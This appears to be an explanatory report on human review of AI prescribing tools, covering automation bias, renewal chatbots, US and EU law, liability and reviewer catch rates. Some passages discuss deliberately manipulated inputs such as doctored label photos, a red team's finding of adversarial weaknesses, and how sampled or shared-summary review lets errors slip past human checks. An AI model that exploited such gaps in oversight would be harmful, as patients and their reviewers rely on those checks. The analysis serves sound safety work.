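# Human Checks on AI-Assisted Prescribing: Oversight, Automation Bias and the Detection of Manipulated Outputs

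## How a prescription is made and where AI enters

A prescription is a clinician's instruction to a pharmacist to supply a specific medicine and dose to a specific patient. In the United States, state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, as Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the work around prescribing. Some systems warn the prescriber about a possible mistake, some draft text for the prescriber to sign, some sort orders for the pharmacist, and a few decide whether a patient may continue a medicine. A clinician or pharmacist usually looks over the output. How much they can catch depends a good deal on what they can see, which differs from step to step.

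*Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, attributes nearly 700,000 emergency visits and 100,000 hospital stays a year to harm from medicines. It cites a general estimate that about half of this harm is preventable.

### One prescription from start to finish

A physician is considering apixaban for a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause clots and strokes. Apixaban is an anticoagulant, a medicine that makes the blood less likely to clot. PSNet divides what happens next into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. A book from the National Academies Press adds monitoring of the patient's response.

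When ordering, the physician chooses the medicine, the dose, how often the patient takes it and for how long. The physician has more information than anyone later in the process, because they can question and examine the patient and open the electronic health record, the file that a clinic or hospital keeps. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what such a record may hold: blood tests of kidney and liver function, blood pressure over time, diagnoses the patient might not mention, past reactions to medicines, and notes from recent hospital stays. Kidney function matters for apixaban, because the kidneys clear part of the drug. But even the physician's information can be incomplete. *When Records Do Not Connect* (Coustasse, 2026) reports that only 70% of US hospitals could send, receive, find and integrate outside information in 2023, so a medicine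 that another hospital started last week may be missing from the list.

The physician then enters the order into a computer, which sends it to the pharmacy. When orders were written on paper, a clerk, pharmacist or technician had to read and interpret them first. Electronic ordering has removed some of the errors at that stage, but others remain. *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies* (El Hajj, Robinson-Barella et al., 2026) reviewed 13 qualitative studies and found that problems with digital technology were one of five broad groups of causes.

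The prescription that reaches the pharmacy is short and usually doesn't state the indication, which is the reason for the medicine. *UAE pharmacists’ attitudes toward including diagnosis or clinical indication on prescription orders* (Hamrouni, 2023) gives the example of Arizona, which requires the date, the patient's name and address, the prescriber's contact details, the drug with its strength, form and quantity, the directions, and any refills, but not the indication. The most commonly used standard for electronic prescriptions has a field for the indication, but prescribers typically leave it blank, according to *Stakeholder views on requiring diagnosis or clinical indication*. PSNet's *How often do prescribers include indications in drug orders?* (2019) summarises a study of more than 4 million outpatient prescriptions at one institution, of which 7.4% stated an indication. Prescriptions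 for chronic diseases included one much less often than prescriptions for symptoms such as pain.

The next step is pharmacist verification, in which the pharmacist reviews the prescription before dispensing. The pharmacist checks for allergies and interactions with other medicines, and under US law must also judge whether the medicine is appropriate and necessary. That judgement requires laboratory values and a list of the patient's other conditions, but Coustasse points out that community pharmacy systems may have no direct link to the records that hold them. The pharmacist often works from the order, the dispensing record (the pharmacy's history of the medicines and doses the patient has received) and what the patient says at the counter.

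The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, describes pharmacists having to guess whether an anticoagulant is for a clot in the leg or for atrial fibrillation. The usual starting dose of apixaban differs between the two, so a pharmacist who does not know the reason for the prescription cannot be sure that the dose is right. Some health systems have narrowed this information gap. *A mixed methods evaluation of a shared electronic health record* studied community pharmacists who could open the general practice's record, and reported better clinical decisions and a service that people perceived as safer.

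At home, patients or their caregivers handle the medicine without professional supervision. Monitoring is needed to find out whether the dose still suits the patient, who may have developed weaker kidneys, begun to bruise easily or started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. Many such changes come to light, if at all, when the prescription runs out and the patient asks for a renewal, which is a new authorisation to continue a medicine already prescribed. Strictly, a refill draws on supply the prescriber has already authorised, but news reports and official documents often use "refill" for both. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued in a joint letter to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board that a refill request may be an important chance to spot a worsening condition or a complication of the medicine.

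In practice, renewal requests in conventional primary care often sit in a queue until a covering clinician approves them with limited attention to recent tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office acknowledges that precise national data on how thorough these reviews are is scarce. Still, it would be a mistake to compare AI renewal with a careful consultation, because many patients never get one.

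### Four places where software acts

The oldest use of software in prescribing is decision support while the physician is writing the order. Decision support gives a clinician alerts or advice about a particular patient, and in electronic prescribing it commonly gives alerts. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built a simulated system of this kind. After the user entered a prescription, an alert appeared with a general warning followed by the details. The user could remove the medicine or override the alert by giving a reason.

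Most alerts of this sort come from rule-based software. People write the rules in advance ("if the patient takes apixaban and the new order is for ibuprofen, warn of bleeding") and the computer applies them the same way every time. This is AI only in a loose sense, but much of what researchers know about how prescribers respond to wrong advice comes from such systems. Current ordering systems use alerts for drug interactions, kidney-related dose changes and duplicate medicines. Coustasse notes that all of these can go wrong when data are incomplete. For example, the apixaban rule gives no warning if apixaban is missing from the patient's list.

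Software that writes drafts and summaries for the prescriber is newer. It uses a large language model, an AI system trained on text to write and answer questions in ordinary language. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, added one to the record system of a European university hospital, where it could draw on the patient's data, the hospital's own documents and the medical literature. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with it, and 64% of the physicians used it daily, mostly to summarise records, look things up and draft notes. A physician considering apixaban could ask such an assistant for the trend in the patient's kidney function instead of opening each test result.

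Other hospitals have used language models for drafts that touch on medicines. At a large Dutch academic hospital, the system described in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* gave a patient's message and selected parts of the chart, such as allergies and the medication list, to GPT-4, which drafted a reply for the clinician. *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* reports a test of instructions to go with electronic prescriptions, carried out before any use with patients. These systems influence what the physician reads before deciding or what the patient reads afterwards, but none of them chooses the drug.

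In the third use, the system itself decides on a renewal. The current example is Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions for Utah residents under an agreement with the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification company.
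2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Image recognition reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient.
3. The system queries Surescripts, a national network that holds dispensing histories, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule differs, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
4. The chatbot asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health.
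5. The system decides whether renewal is appropriate under clinical guidelines. If so, the prescription goes to the pharmacy. Complex or worrying cases go to a physician.

Passing a case to a physician for a decision in this way is called escalation. The conversation runs on generative AI, the family of systems that includes large language models, but within fixed limits. The most important limit is the formulary, the list of about 190 drugs that the programme may handle, including apixaban.

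Doctronic's information about the patient is closer to a pharmacist's than to a physician's. It has the patient's answers, a photograph and the Surescripts data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls a full health record a "clinical narrative" and the Surescripts data a "fill record". If a hospital stopped the apixaban last month after a bleed, the fill record may still show an active prescription, and Doctronic would then depend on the patient to mention the change. According to Perrone, physicians were still reviewing all of these renewals in July 2026, and the company expected to move to full automation soon. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October Utah also had AI pilots from Legion, Nolla and August.

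The fourth use helps the pharmacist. Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón (2026), in *When Silence Signals Safety*, describe machine-learning systems that screen medication orders, rank them for the pharmacist and, in some hospitals and clinics, hold back alerts that look low-risk. These systems learn statistical patterns from past data, rather than following hand-written rules or using a language model, and estimate how likely a new order is to contain an error. An unusual dose of apixaban might therefore go to the top of the pharmacist's queue and a familiar one to the bottom. Language models are also starting to be used to support pharmacists. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, studied one in this role across 16 clinical specialties, in work led from Singapore.

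### Relying on the software too much

The main appeal of each of these uses is that it leaves a person with less to look up. This also brings a risk of automation bias, which means relying on a computer's output instead of finding and weighing the information oneself. For example, a physician might read "kidney function stable" in an AI summary and sign the apixaban order without opening the test results. The habit is hard to notice partly because no harm follows when the summary is right.

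Lyell and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake that physicians can make when the software is wrong. A commission error is following wrong advice from the software. For example, a physician might believe a false alert that apixaban clashes with the patient's blood-pressure tablet, lisinopril, and cancel the apixaban, leaving the patient at higher risk of a stroke. An omission error is missing a problem because the software did not point it out. A patient already on apixaban asks for something for knee pain, and the physician orders naproxen, which raises the risk of bleeding. No alert appears, so the physician assumes the order is safe.

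The terms "commission" and "omission" are used more broadly elsewhere in medicine. PSNet, for instance, applies them to any mistake along the medication pathway, whether or not a computer was involved. Here they refer only to a person's response to software.

### Honest errors and manipulated outputs

Software can be wrong for two reasons. The first is honest error, where nobody meant the output to be wrong. For example, a label in a photograph may be smudged, the medication list may be out of date, or prescribing habits may have changed since the developers trained the model. Language models can also produce fluent statements with no basis in the record. The review *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* cites a 2026 analysis of 200 AI-drafted clinical notes in which clinicians frequently corrected factual details.

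A manipulated output is an AI output that is wrong because someone deliberately altered what the system reads, stores or was trained on. If the output is wrong because a patient forgot to mention a recent bleed, that is an honest error. The two can look the same on the screen, since a renewal for twice the right dose could result from the system misreading a label or from a patient submitting a doctored photograph of one.

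About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. The office judged that the pilot's guardrails substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users. The page also reported that an outside red team, a group hired to attack a system and find its weak points, had identified potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. These findings are compatible because months of ordinary requests can show how often the system fails by accident, but they provide very little evidence about what happens when someone is trying to make it fail and can choose an error that looks routine.

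### Before issue, after issue or on a sample

A physician can check AI-written prescriptions in three ways, and the Doctronic agreement uses each in turn. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that a physician first reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, then reviews renewals soon after they are issued, and finally reviews only a random sample.

Pre-issuance review is the only one of the three in which the physician can stop a wrong prescription before it goes out. It also takes the most time, because a physician has to review every prescription while the patient waits.

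Retrospective review happens after the prescription has gone out. The physician may still see every case and can phone the pharmacy or the patient if they find a mistake, but whether that helps depends on how soon the review happens. A patient who collects the wrong dose of an anticoagulant on Monday may have taken several tablets before anyone reads the file on Wednesday.

Sampling reduces the work further, but it also reduces the share of errors found. If the physician reads a random share *s* of prescriptions and detects a share *c* of the wrong ones among them (the catch rate), the check will on average find *s* × *c* of all wrong prescriptions. A physician who reads one renewal in ten and spots 80% of the errors in them finds about 8% of the total. That may be enough to notice that a system has begun to make a common mistake, but it gives hardly any protection to a particular patient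 and will probably miss a manipulation aimed at a handful of people.

Pharmacists verify prescriptions before patients receive the medicine, whether the physician's review comes before or after the prescription is issued. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreement requires Doctronic to tell the pharmacist which renewals are AI-generated, and the pharmacist can escalate any of them to a physician. When the physician reviews renewals only after they are issued, the pharmacist is the last person who can stop a wrong one before the patient receives the medicine, and may have only a short order, a dispensing record and a label identifying the renewal as AI-generated.

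## Why a clinician or pharmacist is asked to check

A clinician or pharmacist is asked to check what prescribing software produces for four common reasons. The law reserves prescribing to licensed people, and someone has to be accountable for harm. A person may also know or notice something that nobody told the software, and reviewing the output produces evidence about how well the system works. These reasons call for different kinds of check. For example, a signature may satisfy the law, but it adds no new information about the patient if the person signing has seen only the AI's summary.

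### What the law requires

U.S. federal law allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug" (U.S. Code, *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*). A refill is lawful if the prescriber authorised it, either in the original prescription or later by an oral order that the pharmacist writes down. A renewal is a new authorisation, so it needs a practitioner again. The states decide whom to license. Utah waived some of its own rules for Doctronic's renewal chatbot, but a state cannot waive the federal rule.

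Pharmacists have a further duty for controlled substances, drugs such as opioids and stimulants that the government restricts because people misuse them. As of August 2026, *Purpose of issue of prescription*, section 1306.04 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a prescription for a controlled substance to have a legitimate medical purpose and to come from an individual practitioner acting in the usual course of professional practice. The prescriber is responsible for proper prescribing, but the pharmacist who fills the prescription has a "corresponding responsibility". A pharmacist who knowingly fills an order that does not meet these requirements faces penalties, as does the person who issued it. The prescriber must also have state authority and, unless exempt, a federal registration, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations.

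This duty is mainly about whether the prescription is genuine, and it does not cover apixaban, which is not a controlled substance. A pharmacist's duty to check whether a dose of apixaban is right for the patient's kidney function comes from other pharmacy law and from professional standards.

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), introduced in the House as H.R. 238 on 7 January 2025, would allow some AI to prescribe drugs by adding a sentence to the federal rule that counts it as a "practitioner licensed by law". Under the text reproduced by ETO AGORA (2025), a state statute must authorise the technology to prescribe the drug in question, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, must have approved, cleared or authorised the technology. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) pointed out that the bill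 does not specify which drugs or settings it covers, or whether a physician would have to review the prescriptions. In the same report, Stephan Fihn, a physician and professor at the University of Washington, called the idea premature but expected it to happen eventually.

A 2023 version of H.R. 238 died in committee. In July 2026 the bill tracker PolicySoup (2025) still listed the current bill as before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

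In US law, human review also keeps some software out of device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued as final guidance in January, explains which decision support falls outside the legal definition of a medical device under a 2016 law. The software must meet four criteria, two of which concern the clinician. It must support the clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it, and it must let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A warning that apixaban interacts with ibuprofen can qualify. Software is excluded if it gives its recommendations to patients, or if the decision is too urgent for the clinician to review the basis. The guidance replaced a 2022 version that some critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had found too restrictive, according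 to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The FDA's guidance defines automation bias, divides the errors it causes into errors of commission and errors of omission, and warns that the bias increases when a decision is urgent. To help clinicians resist it, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what data the software needs, how it works and how they validated it. It also recommends that the output show where a patient's data are missing or corrupted.

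However, the exemption depends on what the developer *intends* the software to make possible. The recommendations are not binding, and the FDA adds only that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation. A product could therefore meet the criterion even if most users approve its recommendations without opening the explanation.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to human oversight. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people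 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

EU medical device law usually requires an outside body to assess software that informs treatment decisions, and this requirement makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies Article 14 to such products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this date to August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, makers of AI medical devices did not yet have to comply with Article 14 in December 2026.

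These rules explain why a licensed person signs today, but legislators can change all of them. None sets a minimum share of errors that the checker must catch or a minimum time to spend on each prescription. A signature protects the patient only if the person signing can find mistakes.

### Information the software never received

A physician who saw a patient last week may remember that she was unsteady on her feet, which matters for someone taking an anticoagulant. The pharmacist may see bruises on her forearms or notice that she is buying ibuprofen with her apixaban. An AI system lacks this information unless somebody enters it. The FDA guidance assumes that clinicians will contribute such knowledge, since it describes them as combining the software's recommendation with "other information and factors" they are aware of.

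Of the four reasons, this one bears most directly on safety, but it applies only when the reviewer has such information. For example, a company might pay a physician to approve renewals on a screen. The physician has never met the patient and sees only the AI's conclusion and the material the AI used, which is the patient's answers and a photograph of the label. If the patient forgot to mention last month's bleed, neither the system nor the physician has any sign of it.

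Such a physician may still notice something in the shared material that the system missed. A patient might write that they take apixaban "when my heart feels funny", and the system might record that the patient is taking it. A physician would see that the patient has misunderstood, because apixaban prevents clots only if people take it every day. But this depends on the physician reading the same text better than the software does, which becomes less safe to assume as language models improve. A separate source of information is a more durable advantage, and it also helps physicians detect manipulated outputs. A doctored photograph that misleads the system will probably mislead a physician who looks only at the photograph, but a physician who compares it with the pharmacy's dispensing record may spot the difference.

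### Two checks are worth less when they share a source

Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* (2019) described the controlled-substance rules as providing for "at least 2 gatekeepers", the prescriber and the pharmacist. Having two people check is useful because one may catch what the other misses. This happens less often when they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose an AI system drafts 10,000 prescriptions and 100 of them are wrong (all figures here are illustrative). The prescriber catches 60 of the wrong ones and the pharmacist catches half of the remaining 40, so 20 wrong prescriptions reach patients.

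Now suppose the prescriber and the pharmacist both rely on the same AI summary of the patient's record. The summary leaves out a recent fall in kidney function, so an apixaban dose that is now too high looks fine to both. Many of the errors that got past the prescriber will get past the pharmacist for the same reason. If the pharmacist catches only a fifth of the 40 remaining errors, 32 reach patients.

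| Illustrative figures | Pharmacist has a separate source | Both rely on the same AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts among 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Caught by the prescriber | 60 | 60 |
| Caught by the pharmacist among the other 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong prescriptions that reach patients | 20 | 32 |

If *W* drafts are wrong, the number that reach patients is *W* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*), where *p* is the share of wrong drafts the prescriber catches and *q* is the share the pharmacist catches *among those the prescriber missed*. Testing the pharmacist alone on all *W* wrong drafts gives a different number, which is easy to mistake for *q*. The pharmacist could do well on that test and still catch few of the errors the prescriber missed.

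For example, suppose the pharmacist catches 50 of the 100 errors in such a test. If the pharmacist's mistakes are unrelated to the prescriber's, those 50 will include about 30 of the 60 errors that the prescriber caught and 20 of the 40 that the prescriber missed. If both rely on the same summary, the 50 might instead include 42 that the prescriber caught and only 8 that the prescriber missed. The pharmacist scores 50% either way, but 20 errors reach patients in the first case and 32 in the second. In principle, anywhere from 0 to 40 errors could reach patients with that score.

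The prescriber and the pharmacist will probably miss some of the same errors even without AI, because some errors are hard for anybody to see. Each may also check less carefully because they know the other is checking. A shared summary adds to the overlap because any error it hides is hidden from both of them.

With these figures, giving the pharmacist a separate source reduces the errors that reach patients from 32 to 20. If both still relied on the summary, the prescriber's catch rate would have to rise from 60% to 75% to get the same result, which is a lot to expect from asking people to be more careful. Giving the pharmacist access to the laboratory results may well be easier, although many community pharmacies do not have that access today.

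### Someone has to answer for harm

The Comité de Bioética de España's *Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (2026), a joint opinion with its counterparts in Portugal and Italy, distinguishes responsibility, a moral duty, from liability, a legal obligation. Software cannot take on either. A patient cannot sue it because it has no legal personality, and it has no professional licence that can be revoked, whereas a physician or pharmacist has a licence and usually insurance.

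Patients seem to want a human check. Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, said in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that patients want AI to support clinicians, not replace them, and want clear accountability if things go wrong.

However, this is a reason to make somebody answerable, not necessarily the person who reviews the prescription. The company that built the system or the clinic that chose to use it could answer for its errors. The company can also correct the software, which the reviewer usually cannot do.

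It is often unclear who would pay. In the United States, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New guidance on responsible use of AI*, write that it is uncertain who should set the rules, validate the models and pay when things go wrong. According to the joint opinion, EU rules meant to protect patients may leave gaps in liability. In the United Kingdom, members of the National AI Commission agreed at their second meeting that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to using AI in healthcare.

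When nobody has settled who is liable, the blame may fall on whoever signed. Mark DasGupta of the Pharmacists' Defence Association, which represents pharmacists in the UK, warned at a trade show in Birmingham on 11 October 2026 that pharmacists risk becoming "liability sinks" while the regulation of AI is in its infancy (Bone, 2026, *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*). The phrase is modelled on the heat sink, a part that draws unwanted heat away from a machine. A University of York preprint, *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same argument about clinicians in general. It argues that AI-supported decision-making may reduce the clinician to a "sense check" on the AI, while the law still holds them accountable for decisions whose basis they could neither understand nor control. The preprint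 adds that this could worsen the "second victim" experience, the distress of clinicians involved in harming a patient.

The objection is a good one, as the 40 errors the prescriber missed in the example show. Suppose 10 of them contradict a kidney test that was one click away, and the other 30 depend on a hospital stay that appears nowhere in the records the prescriber can open. It is reasonable to hold the prescriber accountable for the 10. Blaming the prescriber for the other 30 would not have protected those patients, because the prescriber could not have found the errors. It might also shield the company from the consequences of its mistakes and give it less reason to fix them.

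One reply is to make whoever can control a risk liable for it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise the government. The commission's recommendations, published on 10 September 2026 in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), come close to this. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a model in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators have distinct duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a provider should state which risks each controls, so that frontline staff do not carry "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The commission also wants patients to have access to redress if their care falls below a reasonable standard.

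The government has not yet set out its response to these recommendations. In the Healthcare Management article, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed the commission's recognition of the liability-sink problem. But she was disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law, which governs when a manufacturer must pay for a defective product. This omission matters because a contract can settle how a manufacturer and a hospital share costs, but it does not necessarily decide whom an injured patient can sue.

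Meanwhile, pharmacists have to work with the guidance that exists. The Pharmacists' Defence Association published its own in August 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *PDA becomes latest pharmacy body to publish AI guidance*). A month later, Marshall (2026) noted in *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies* that pharmacists had been waiting more than 18 months for clarity about their responsibilities.

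The other reply is to keep the reviewer answerable, but only for errors they had a fair chance of catching. To have that chance, the reviewer needs enough time, access to the original records and the authority to refuse. A pharmacist who has all of these can reasonably answer for what they approve. If the pharmacist lacks them, their signature does little to protect the patient, though it still gives the patient someone to blame.

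### What review reveals about the system

Every correction a reviewer makes provides some evidence about the software. If physicians keep changing the dose in AI-drafted renewals for patients over 80, the developer learns that the system is weak there. Earlier tests could not have covered every clinic and every kind of patient. The UK commission recommends monitoring AI devices continuously throughout their working lives, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. HTN describes a related proposal for a process through which manufacturers would report declines in a device's performance.

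Accurx, whose AI software writes clinical notes, already does a version of this. Satya Raghuvanshi, a vice-president at the company and a former NHS doctor, told Healthcare Management that clinicians sign off every note before it enters the record. This protects the individual patient. The company also measures the system by reviewing a random sample of notes each month, and it feeds every problem back into the product.

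Sign-offs alone are a poor measure of the software's accuracy, because they record only the errors that reviewers notice. In the example of 10,000 drafts, if a prescriber catches 60 of the 100 wrong ones, the log will show an error rate of 0.6%, when the true rate is 1%. If the prescriber gets tired or starts to trust the system more, and catches only 20, the logged rate falls to 0.2%. The software then appears to make a third as many errors as before, but only because the prescriber is missing more of them.

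For the same reason, high concordance, meaning that the reviewer nearly always agrees with the AI, could mean either that the AI is nearly always right or that the reviewer has stopped looking. Telling these apart requires knowing the catch rate. If the catch rate is 60% and the log contains 60 errors, the AI probably made about 100 errors in total (60 ÷ 0.6).

If nobody knows the catch rate, a second reviewer can help estimate it. Two people review the same drafts separately, and the estimated number of wrong drafts is the number the first person finds, times the number the second finds, divided by the number both find. If one finds 60, the other finds 50 and they have 30 in common, the estimate is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second.

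This works only if their mistakes are unrelated. When both reviewers read the same AI summary and catch 42 of the same errors, the estimated total number of errors falls to 60 × 50 ÷ 42, or about 71. The shared summary lets more errors through and also makes the system look better than it is. Agreement between reviewers is therefore a poor way to judge a system if they all work from what the system shows them.

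The need for evidence is the only one of the four reasons that naturally weakens over time. Once there is enough good evidence that a system is reliable for a certain group of medicines, checking a sample is enough to monitor it. Utah's plan to reduce review in stages follows this logic. But the evidence has to come from reviews that could have found the errors. Robertson and Cohen describe guidance from the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI that recommends validating models on local patient data. This tests a system without relying on reviewers to notice its mistakes during ordinary work.

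### When the AI is more accurate than its checker

The case for review so far has assumed that the person can improve on the AI's work, but that is getting harder to defend. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes the company's study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, which compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%, so the AI's advantage was not confined to very hard cases. If the AI is right this much more often, the case for review has to explain why a physician should be able to overrule it.

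This is a serious question for diagnosis, but the study leaves it open for prescribing, for several reasons. The first is that diagnosing and prescribing are different tasks. Someone who has correctly diagnosed atrial fibrillation still has to decide whether this patient should have apixaban, at what dose, and whether to continue it after a nosebleed that lasted an hour. A system that is excellent at naming diseases could still be mediocre at noticing that a patient has stopped taking the tablets.

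The simulation also gave both sides a case file containing the answers to their questions, which real prescribing often lacks. In a renewal, the dangerous fact may be missing from every record available to the system, and the patient may not think to mention it. Skill in reasoning does not help much without that fact. A daughter collecting her father's prescription may tell the pharmacist that he fell, and the pharmacist can act on this without being a better diagnostician than the AI.

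The study also measured the AI and the physicians separately, whereas the case for review depends on whether the AI does better with a reviewer than alone. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve the result if they catch some of its errors and seldom introduce errors into its correct work.

In the illustrative figures, the prescriber catches 60 wrong drafts, but 9,900 drafts were right to begin with. If the prescriber wrongly changes more than 60 of those, or about 0.6%, the review adds more errors than it removes (counting every error as equally harmful). Suppose a better AI makes only 10 errors in 10,000 drafts and the prescriber catches 6 of them. The review then adds more errors than it removes if the prescriber wrongly changes more than 6 of the 9,990 correct drafts, or about 0.06%. So the objection gets stronger as the software improves, and a policy of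 always letting the physician have the final word could eventually do more harm than good.

A reviewer who mistakenly doubts the AI's dose and replaces it with their own produces a wrong prescription, whereas one who checks the laboratory results or phones the patient usually causes only a delay. Delays can also do harm, since a patient who runs out of apixaban is at higher risk of a stroke, but the reviewer can often resolve the doubt in minutes. This suggests giving reviewers the power to stop a prescription and investigate it, without assuming that their first opinion is better than the AI's.

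The best evidence would come from a trial that issued some renewals on the AI's decision alone and others after review, and counted the errors reviewers added as well as those they removed. The result would still apply only to ordinary patients and honest records. If someone deliberately fed the system false information, the reviewer's usefulness would depend mostly on whether they had another source to check it against.

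## What prescribers do when the software is wrong

A second source helps only if the reviewer opens it, takes in the relevant part and trusts it over the software. Researchers test whether people do this by planting errors in simulated cases, because in a working clinic nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. The most direct experiment on prescribing dates from 2017 and used rule-based alerts, so it is outdated as a guide to AI. It is still direct evidence about people, because its participants had to choose whether to accept what was on the screen or check it, much as a physician reading an AI summary does today.

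### False alerts and missing alerts

Lyell and colleagues ran this experiment with 120 medical students at Australian universities, who were in the last two years of their degrees and would soon start work as junior doctors. Each student completed nine scenarios on the simulated prescribing system. Every scenario gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, only one of which was dangerous for that patient. The students had to prescribe the safe medicines and leave out any they thought were errors. A pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

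In three scenarios the system gave no alerts, and the students knew this. In three others it gave a correct alert about the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and gave a false alert about a safe one. Prescribing the dangerous medicine was an omission error, and dropping the safe one because of the false alert was a commission error.

The students had a fair chance of getting these right. They had no time limit and could open a standard drug reference from within the system, which contained enough information to identify each error. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference and follow it if the two disagreed.

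The table gives the share of scenarios in which students made each kind of error. It leaves out cases in which a student never triggered the planned interruption.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Increase from wrong alerts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission errors, simple scenario | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 33.3 |
| Omission errors, simple with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 24.5 |
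| Omission errors, complex scenario | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 26.7 |
| Commission errors, simple scenario | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% | 65.8 |
| Commission errors, simple with interruption | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% | 53.5 |
| Commission errors, complex scenario | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% | 51.7 |

The increases that Lyell and colleagues write with a percent sign are differences between error rates, in percentage points. In relative terms, omission errors rose by more than half, from 49.1% of all scenarios without alerts to 77.8% of those with wrong alerts. Commission errors rose almost ninefold, from 7.4% to 64.3%. The researchers also report that wrong alerts increased errors by 86.6%, which is the relative change in the total number of errors, from 320 to 597. These totals include copying mistakes unrelated to the alerts.

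Even without the software, the students missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines, and wrong alerts made them worse at this. Correct alerts cut the share they missed to 8.3%. In those remaining cases, the students saw a correct warning and overrode it. One reason they commonly gave was that the patient already took the medicine. This is worrying for renewals, because every renewal is for a medicine the patient already takes.

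Counting both kinds of error together, students made on average 0.57 errors per scenario without alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with wrong ones. Correct alerts therefore prevented about 0.43 errors per scenario and wrong alerts added about 0.85. If the alerts are wrong in a share *w* of scenarios, harm equals benefit when 0.85 × *w* = 0.43 × (1 − *w*), which makes *w* about one third. This suggests that alerts can be better than none even if they are wrong in almost a third of scenarios. The calculation treats a missed lethal medicine and a needlessly dropped one as equally bad, and it assumes that students would rely on the alerts to the same extent however often they failed.

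### Why the students missed the errors

Doctors often prescribe while busy and interrupted, so Lyell and colleagues tested whether overload could explain automation bias. They found that neither complexity nor interruptions significantly changed the errors that students made with wrong alerts. The complex scenarios had eight medicines instead of three, and 17 pieces of information to consider instead of six. In the interrupted ones, a dose calculation appeared while the student was reading about a drug, and the student had to finish it before continuing. Omission errors were 4.2 points lower in complex scenarios than in simple ones, and interruptions changed them by only 0.1 points.

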